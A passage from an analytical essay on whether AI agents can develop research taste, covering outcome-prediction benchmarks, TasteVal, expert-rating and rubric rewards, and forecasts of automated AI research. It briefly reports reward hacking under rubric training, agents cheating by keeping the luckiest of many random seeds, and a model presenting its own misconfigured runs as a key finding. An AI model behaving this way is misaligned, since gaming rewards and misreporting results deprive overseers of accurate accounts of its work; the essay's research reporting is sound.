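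In early 2025, Moonshot AI adapted Muon for larger models by adding weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, and adjusting the optimizer's step size. Moonshot used the adapted version to train Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. Zhipu AI also used Muon to train GLM-4.5, which it released the same month.

The contest probably shortened the lag because it removed the usual reasons for distrusting a new optimiser. A researcher writing a paper has little incentive to tune the old method, but in a contest a rival can take the record by tuning AdamW better. Checking a result takes minutes, so nobody has to trust the inventor's description.

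One success can't establish how much the contest mattered, and Adam also spread quickly without a contest. Muon is closely related to Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018, so its lag could be seven years instead of one. The contest measured speed at only one small model size, so it could not show whether the gain shrinks in larger models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) also reports that it does, and Moonshot had to find out for itself that Muon was still useful in larger models.

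### Predicting results without running the experiment

If models could predict experimental results, they could reject many ideas without using computing power to test them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that a single paper had compared, removed the results, and asked which method did better on most of the paper's tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it search older papers. On 1,585 later pairs it was right 77% of the time, up from just over 51% before training. As in Tong and colleagues' citation test, the model saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times. Guessing separately for each order would score 25%, while guessing once per pair and keeping that answer would score 50%.

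On 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 29 right (64.4%) and the majority vote of five experts got 22 (48.9%). A difference of seven pairs could be due to chance, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. In a stricter test of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

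In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and trained a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights. Training raised its accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. The starting score was below 25% because the untrained model often changed its answer when the two ideas were swapped, so part of the gain came from learning to be consistent.

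The 77.1% score doesn't measure how well the model forecasts, because the training and test ideas came from the same years. The model could have learned which kinds of method were winning in 2020 and applied that to other methods from 2020. Its main versions scored only 46% to 49% on newer leaderboards outside language processing, about the same as GPT-5. The best version scored 67.5% on the test pairs from Wen, Si and colleagues.

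Mule and colleagues also rewarded the model for correct answers that came with reasons, and one version stopped giving reasons. When they penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before answering. Another version often said that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions had no dates.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked models to predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. They had models propose and carry out 288 changes to working solutions for eight old data-science competitions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the result of each change from the task, the code and a description of the idea.

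For the 269 usable ideas, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in results (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.49). If both predictions and results follow bell curves, choosing the idea it ranks highest would on average give √0.49, or 70%, of the improvement from choosing the best one. That would save a lot of computing when there are many candidates. But all five models underestimated large effects, and Opus 5.5's *R*<sup>2</sup> ranged from 0.39 to 0.94 across the tasks. In one case it predicted a clear loss from a change that produced a clear gain.

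Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help decide which experiments to run first but can't yet replace them. Their tasks were probably easier to predict than new research, because each run took at most 15 minutes and the models may have read about what worked in these competitions. But they ran each idea only once, so even a perfect judge might have scored well below an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 1.

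A reward based on a model's predictions of benchmark results would be a proxy for a proxy, because the benchmark results themselves stand in for later usefulness. It is safer to use the predictions to choose which experiments to run, because running the experiments will reveal any wrong predictions about the ideas chosen.

### TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose and interpret a series of experiments. They wrote eight new tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile requests, and kept the details private so that no model could learn the answers in advance. One sample task, which they did not use in the evaluation, is to pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool ten times as large so that a small model does well in nine languages.

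The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a second model writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports back. The researcher then decides what to try next. The second model is always Claude Opus 4.8, so the model being tested can't win by writing better code. Each attempt can use 40 hours of computing on the chip and 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, with at least two on each task. The experts had the same limits and the same programmer, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. For a model that matches or beats that attempt,

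compute multiplier = computing the expert used / computing the model needed to reach the expert's score

If an expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model's final score is worse than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's final score instead.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | |
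| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Best human attempt | 1 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Opus 5.5 was therefore 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for theirs. It refused one task, but excluding that task for everyone changed its multiplier only to 2.25. The interval is wide because there are so few tasks and a model's multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude between them. The interval also doesn't account for chance in which experts took part. With an average of three experts per task, a few stronger recruits could have raised the baseline considerably.

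The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of computing used, doubled only every 14.6 months, and this pace did not increase. Recent progress has therefore mostly been in reaching a good result sooner. The multiplier also does not measure how far a model ends up beyond the expert.

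People still had some advantages. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. An agent with that habit would easily mistake chance gains for real ones, a mistake that has produced false advances in machine learning.

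### Does TasteVal measure taste?

Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they chose tasks with quick and reliable feedback. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the tasks run on a single chip, far less than frontier research uses. They also hid the score on four tasks, so models had to work out their own measure of progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant. The experts never tried this version, so their performance might have fallen just as much.

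A more basic objection is that doing well on a given metric doesn't show taste in choosing problems. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and they say that TasteVal leaves out picking problems. Someone else has already chosen the problem and the measure of success. In the history of convolutional networks, a task like TasteVal's could have tested the ability to lower the error on ImageNet, but not the judgment that a million labelled photographs were worth collecting.

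The distinction isn't completely sharp, because a researcher with a fixed goal still has to choose which smaller questions to pursue. Experts had the same goals and feedback as the best model, but the model used the feedback more efficiently. That is good evidence that the model is skilled at a large part of a researcher's work, and a person could still supply the problems.

TasteVal's implications for originality are less clear. A model classified 540 of the AI researchers' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. But none of the human submissions had one either. Of these, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing method and 8% modified a component. Working for forty hours on one chip may favour combining known methods, so the result doesn't show that models are less inventive than experts.

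TasteVal also doesn't test whether quick experiments can stand in for late outcomes, because each task's final score is itself the goal. A model could have a multiplier of 100 and still be no better than anyone else at predicting which small results will matter in ten years.

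## Can expert opinion replace the missing outcome?

Experienced researchers choose which ideas to pursue long before anyone knows whether those ideas will succeed. A reward based on their judgment could let a research agent learn without waiting for outcomes. But this would work only if experts agree enough for a model to learn from them and their opinions at least partly predict which ideas will succeed.

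### Which proposals do AI safety researchers prefer?

AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, is a natural place to try this because many of its questions have no quick measure of success. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict which safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. The work was done for a fellowship at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

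They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and worked out questions that might have led to it, such as why defences that do well on benchmarks fail against new attacks. The same model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automatic selection cut these to three per question, leaving 135 proposals for 45 questions.

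Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

Guessing would give 50% agreement. Researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues therefore kept pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This gave them 166 pairs, which fell to 92 when they limited each proposal to ten appearances. They estimate that other researchers agree with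 the preferred choice in 77% of the 92 pairs.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, at 60%, and the lowest score was 41%. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would typically have scored about 60% too, so Fable 5's score is weak evidence of skill. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 chose correctly 69% of the time. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to.

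### What a filter for agreement removes

Agreement between experts is not the same as accuracy. If two experts each pick the better proposal with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, then

agreement = *p*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

Experts would agree 77% of the time if each were right 87% of the time, but also if each were right only 13% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the scores can't be used to rule out the second case. That case is implausible for typical proposals, but it may be realistic for an idea that most of a field wrongly dismisses.

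The researchers made about 540 comparisons between proposals for the same question, and only 19 passed the tests for confidence and score gap. Many of the rest were close calls, which a benchmark can reasonably leave out, but others involved real disputes. Baig and colleagues classified 129 disagreements from the discussions and traced 17% to somebody misreading the proposal and 9% to somebody not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality.

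Removing misreadings improves the labels, but removing disagreements about whether a technique will work can discard important ideas, because ideas that are recognised late often begin with such a dispute. A filter that kept only confident, widely shared opinions would probably have dropped backpropagation in 1982, when Rumelhart and Hinton disagreed about it.

Filtering can also make the labels for such ideas less accurate. Suppose the better idea is ahead of its time in 50 of 1,000 pairs, and each expert chooses correctly 80% of the time in the other pairs but only 30% of the time in those 50. The table shows what happens if three experts judge each pair independently and we keep only unanimous verdicts.

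| | One expert's verdict on every pair | Unanimous verdicts only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs kept | 950 | 494 |
| Ahead-of-time pairs kept | 50 | about 19 |
| Correct labels overall | 78% | 95% |
| Correct labels for ahead-of-time pairs | 30% | 7% |

The filtered data look much cleaner, but a model trained on them would learn more firmly to reject the ideas that were ahead of their time. If experts were evenly split on those 50 pairs instead, the filter would remove three-quarters of them and leave the model few examples to learn from.

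The filter in *TASTE* was looser than this because it didn't require unanimity. In 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores went against the preferred choice. However, three researchers supplied the preferred choice in 79 of the pairs, so a model trained to match these choices would largely learn those researchers' taste.

Some unusual ideas probably never reached the experts, because the automatic selection favoured proposals that resembled the 93 human-written ones. Baig and colleagues say this improved quality but reduced novelty. But the experts themselves tended to prefer proposals that models rated as more novel and less practical.

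### Ideas rated before and after the work

Testing whether expert opinion predicts results requires carrying out the ideas that experts have judged. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea about language models to carry out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Reviewers had scored all of them in an earlier study.

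The participants spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing who or what had proposed them. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
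|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas started ahead of the human ideas on every measure but finished behind on all of them, and their scores fell significantly more. The study shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas. It doesn't establish that the human ideas were better, because the final differences were not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once.

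Reviewers who saw only an idea often assumed that the method would work. Those who saw the project could check whether it did, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Reviewers had given some AI-generated ideas credit for proposing ambitious studies with native speakers or other experts, but participants used automatic scoring instead. They did so in six projects, and excluding those projects did not change the conclusion.

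For most measures, an idea's score before the work correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. Noise explains some of this, because each project had only four or five reviews. If half of the variation in each set of scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. In addition, all the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, and the model that wrote the AI ideas is now old.

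Even so, the study shows a serious risk in using expert ratings of untested ideas as a reward. The system's ideas received inflated scores even though it hadn't been trained to please these reviewers. Training on the ratings would reinforce whatever impressed the reviewers, including unrealistic promises. A hundred hours of work exposed much of the problem. But the final scores were also expert opinions, formed within months, so they can't show whether reviewers would recognise an idea whose value takes ten years to become clear.

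### Models in place of experts

Asking experts is faster than waiting a decade, but it takes a lot of their time. The researchers in *TASTE* spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. At that rate, a training run with 1,000 questions and eight proposals per question would need more than 1,300 hours of expert time for a single opinion on each proposal. Developers therefore usually use a language model instead of experts.

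*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably six models judge novelty. The researchers used reviews of ICLR submissions to choose highly rated papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed, and poorly rated papers whose originality most had disputed and none had praised. They also paired the praised papers with simple AI-generated ideas, which they assumed were less novel. A computer science professor who judged 30 of those pairs without knowing the sources chose the human idea every time.

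Small changes to the instructions had large effects, even though these comparisons should have been easy. One prompt included a sentence saying that reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. Removing that sentence changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 56% of the pairs that included an AI idea and lowered its accuracy by 53 percentage points, with ties counted as wrong answers. The same change could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. Letting models read related papers or reason for longer helped little.

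Some combinations worked well. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 90 out of 100 when it judged ideas one at a time and some of them were AI-generated. But it is hard to know in advance which combination to trust. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model, changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. A research agent's reward could therefore depend heavily on prompt wording its developers chose without much thought.

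The model judge in *HindSight* rated two very different systems almost equally, and such judges seem to be weakest at the extremes. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) compared six models' novelty scores with human scores on a five-point scale. The models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4 and rarely identified the most or least novel ideas correctly. A reward based on such scores would be only slightly higher for an exceptional idea than for a fairly good one.

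### Better designs, weaker questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested whether models choose good problems, which TasteVal did not. Their test was in political economy, so the results may not carry over to machine learning. They gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, then asked the models to propose studies of American politics.

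Doctoral students in American politics and AI models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which. They judged which study design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important if nobody yet knew the answer.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but designs from nearly all the 2026 models beat Snyder's more than half the time. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule separates otherwise similar groups. The newer models' questions still usually lost to Snyder's.

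This could mean that models are worse at choosing questions than at designing studies. But Hall and Myers found that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, and they suggest that the quality of a question may not be a clear enough target for a model. Graders with no shared standard should have preferred the models' questions about half the time, so the models' losses suggest that the graders shared some preference, unless it came mainly from the AI graders. Using highly cited papers also made the comparison hard for the models, because those papers' questions had already proved popular with other researchers.

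### Grading criteria as a reward

Developers can break expert judgment into specific criteria instead of asking for an overall opinion. Human experts could write the criteria, but in the main experiments models have extracted them from published papers. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) took a research goal and ten criteria from each of 6,872 machine learning papers. One goal was to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. Its criteria included full automation and a rule for when to stop revising.

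A model with 30 billion weights read each goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model, which could also see the criteria, graded it:

reward = criteria satisfied / total criteria − penalty for breaking the length or format rules

Grading was easier than planning because the grader had access to what the original researchers had considered. After training, experts preferred the new model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons. They also judged 84% of the extracted criteria necessary for a good plan. However, they usually found the trained model's plans less feasible and harder to follow, and nobody carried them out.

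Training for too long produced reward hacking. After about 120 steps, the frozen grader's scores kept rising while those of a stronger model stopped keeping pace. The plans were gaining superfluous details that may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100, but developers training the most capable model would have no stronger model to check the scores against.

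Some criteria can also be too easy to satisfy. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could infer between 12% and 34% of the criteria in earlier datasets from the question alone. If three of ten criteria repeat the question, a plan can earn 30% of the reward by paraphrasing it. *PaperGym* reduced the share to 3.7% by drawing the question from a paper's goal and background and the criteria from its method and experiments. Models trained on the new data improved on five sets of test questions, though another model scored their answers.

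This solution may increase the pressure to conform. When the question includes fewer details, whoever writes the plan has to guess more of the original researchers' choices. Suppose a 2016 paper used GANs to produce sharper pictures, and one criterion required a way to keep the two competing networks in balance. A plan to use diffusion would fail that criterion, although diffusion later became the better method.

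### What a model could learn from experts

A reward based on expert opinion could still teach a model a lot. Experts know which experiments lack a proper comparison, which ideas somebody has already tried and which plans are too vague to carry out. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn some of this from criteria. A model trained on many experts' opinions could outperform a typical expert, because individual misreadings would average out.

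A model trained on expert opinion would still learn the mistakes that most experts share. A model trained in 1972 to match Minsky's opinion of neural networks would have rejected Werbos's account of backpropagation, and would have been more certain to reject it the more closely it matched Minsky. Goel and colleagues avoid part of this problem by leaving judgments of novelty and scientific value to the people who set the goals. But a research agent would need to make those judgments itself to choose its own problems.

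Expert standards also change. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) collected 7,938 ratings from 63 researchers in two waves and included one unchanged idea for comparison. It warns that a system tuned to one round of ratings may lose its apparent gains when the researchers' standards shift. Developers can collect new ratings instead of waiting for citations, but those ratings will change only after the experts have changed their minds.

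Disagreement may therefore be more useful than agreement for finding neglected ideas. When experts disagree because they expect different experimental results, an agent could run the experiment instead of discarding the idea. This would not help with ideas that nobody can yet test or that every expert dismisses.

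## How far do slow outcomes limit automated AI research?

No reward tried so far reliably picks out good ideas that nobody can yet test, but AI research might advance quickly without one. Forecasts differ by more than a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. Two weeks later, Patel hosted a debate between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50% that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil gave a chance of about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

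### Why judgement might be the bottleneck

Feedback on an experiment arrives much sooner than feedback on the choice of project. If skills improve only as fast as feedback arrives, agents should become good at running experiments long before they become good at choosing projects.

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers for Epoch AI. All eight expected this order, with automation over the next five years centring on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. They disagreed about the pace. Two predicted that within five years agents would turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments, while another called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% extremely optimistic. Only two years later, OpenAI's "research intern" could do much of what the first two predicted.

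Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". Their evidence includes an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

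The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with directions much like the original authors' own, but ruled them out using small or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Automatic reviews identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

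Two papers are a tiny sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and both models are now out of date. A single experiment also can't show that a gap is growing. More importantly, these failures have little to do with outcomes that take years. An expert could see almost at once that the datasets were too small, so developers could train agents to avoid that mistake without waiting to learn which papers last. The experiment is good evidence that agents lacked some skills that are hard to score automatically, but weak evidence that slow outcomes are the reason.

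Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, add an argument from Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that is sped up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI does half of the work 100 times as fast, the whole job gets only about twice as fast. If it does 95% of the work at that speed, the whole job gets about 17 times as fast.

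The law may be a poor guide to the harm done by bad taste. Owen's interviewees said that high-level planning takes relatively little time but is crucial to a project's productivity. If people kept that task and agents did the rest, research could still speed up a great deal. If agents did the planning badly, the main loss would be computing power wasted on failed projects, which the law leaves out. Counting automated tasks has a similar weakness. Epoch AI has listed over sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current systems automate each, but one unautomated task could matter more than twenty automated ones.

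### Improvements that show within days

Much of AI research needs little foresight, because the benefit of a faster program or a better mix of training data is clear within days. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of such work by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes, or further trains, an existing model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two AI models on a single task, so it doesn't measure how much faster people are with AI than without it.

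Estimates for whole companies vary more. After spending three months inside Anthropic, METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. In late November, The News International reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

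Both of Google DeepMind's statements could be true. AI might have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, or its contribution might have grown in the weeks between the two statements. But the October report is stronger evidence than an executive's remark in an interview because it included measurements. It attributed the above-trend score of the company's newest model to more computing power and investment.

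Another reason for caution is that agents seem to handle much shorter tasks in real research than their benchmark scores suggest. Forecasters often use METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

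The claim that progress comes mostly from small improvements is also doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gain they could explain to two large changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Neither idea was neglected for long, so large improvements don't always take long to be recognized. But both relied on backpropagation, which had taken decades to become widely accepted.

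### Many trials instead of good choices

Agents might also make up for poor choices by trying far more ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) proposes that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of 'taste'". In the experiment behind this claim, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. Their score was

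gap recovered = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result)

Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

In a later experiment that compared agents with more people, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents try to reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery. In each attempt, the agents trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and the result was scored on a set of benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents' methods also worked on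 an unseen test and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. They could learn from each result and try again, while the people could not revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would typically put the top score more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model's general abilities were intact. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

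They also ran a fairer test of whether human judgement helps, starting 30 runs from a researcher's idea and letting the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. On problems like these, the starting idea seems to matter little, perhaps because agents can quickly drop a bad one.

How far more trials can make up for weaker research taste depends on how much time and compute each trial takes. If 10% of an experienced researcher's ideas work and only 1% of an agent's do, the researcher needs 22 trials for a 90% chance of at least one success, and the agent needs 230. At half an hour each, the agent's trials would take less than five days on one chip. If each trial took a month on a laboratory's largest cluster, the researcher would need almost two years and the agent about 19.

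Results from small trials can also be misleading. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. The model improved by half a point, which could have been noise. They tested only that one idea and suspect that they adapted it poorly. The agents also found ways to cheat, such as training with many random seeds and keeping the luckiest result.

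Many small trials can speed up ordinary progress, but they can't show the value of an idea that works only at a scale nobody has tried. Wen and colleagues argue that if taste means only picking directions that end in good results, it is "debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". In their experiment, though, ideas that used reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models and might have worked on more capable ones. An agent that judged those ideas by their scores would have dropped them.

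### Does skill in mathematics carry over?

In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Patel, who earlier that year had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, says AI's progress in areas with checkable answers was part of what changed his mind. A program can check a formal proof as soon as it is written, so a model can make a huge number of attempts and learn from each without waiting for mathematicians to take an interest.

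Solving a hard problem also requires judgement. A mathematician has to choose an approach and decide which intermediate results to prove, and no checker scores those choices directly. Models have evidently learned to make many such choices well from rewards that arrive only at the end of an attempt. If they can do the same when looking for a better training method, much of AI research could speed up.

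But checking that a proof is correct doesn't show whether its ideas deserve attention. Mathematics has also been slow to recognize important ideas, and Sanderson estimated that the ideas behind group theory took about a century to be recognized. People had already judged the famous problems of 2026 important. Success on them is good evidence that AI can pursue a known goal, but much weaker evidence that it can tell which new goals or concepts will prove fruitful.

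Tests of more open-ended work give mixed results. TasteVal suggests that the best models can already choose short experiments more efficiently than experts. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, included tasks that need more judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

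In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to automate its own work by giving six models 11 realistic tasks and grading them by the standards it expects of employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into usable experiments. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

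*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November trial, in which Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task. If the two trials were equally difficult, the leading score rose by 17 points in about a month, which is evidence against a fixed barrier. But Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, so the skills that benchmarks measure don't automatically carry over to open-ended work.

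### Learning before the field does

A laboratory can often learn whether an idea works long before the field accepts it, because it can test the idea in its next model within months. Moonshot AI, for example, trained a very large model with Muon less than a year after the method appeared. Agents can also keep complete records of what failed. Wen and colleagues suggest training future agents on these records, which would supply some of the abandoned ideas missing from published research.

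A lab that relies on private results spends less time persuading other people, but it needs just as long to obtain the evidence. In 1989, Bell Labs had a network that could read digits but no practical way to test a much larger one on photographs.

People acquire taste without waiting decades for outcomes, but current models may not learn from experience as well as people do. Epoch AI tested this by having models play a complicated board game repeatedly, and reported in *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) that it saw little evidence of improvement. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. Newer models may do better, and developers can train a new model on what earlier ones tried.

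Human taste is good evidence that ordinary projects can be judged well, but it gives little reason to expect early recognition of ideas like backpropagation, which even Hinton doubted at first. If experienced people can't recognise such ideas early, agents could match human taste and still miss them. Agents could still speed up AI research without that ability, since human researchers have made progress without it.

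Agents might have shortened part of backpropagation's delay. The mirror-symmetry demonstration needed so little computation that it could have been run long before 1986, so agents trying many small experiments might have found it around 1970. But the field would still have had to wait for faster computers and more data. Patel expects automated research to compress a great deal of progress into one year. Whether slow outcomes would prevent that depends largely on how much of the progress requires ideas whose value nobody can yet test.
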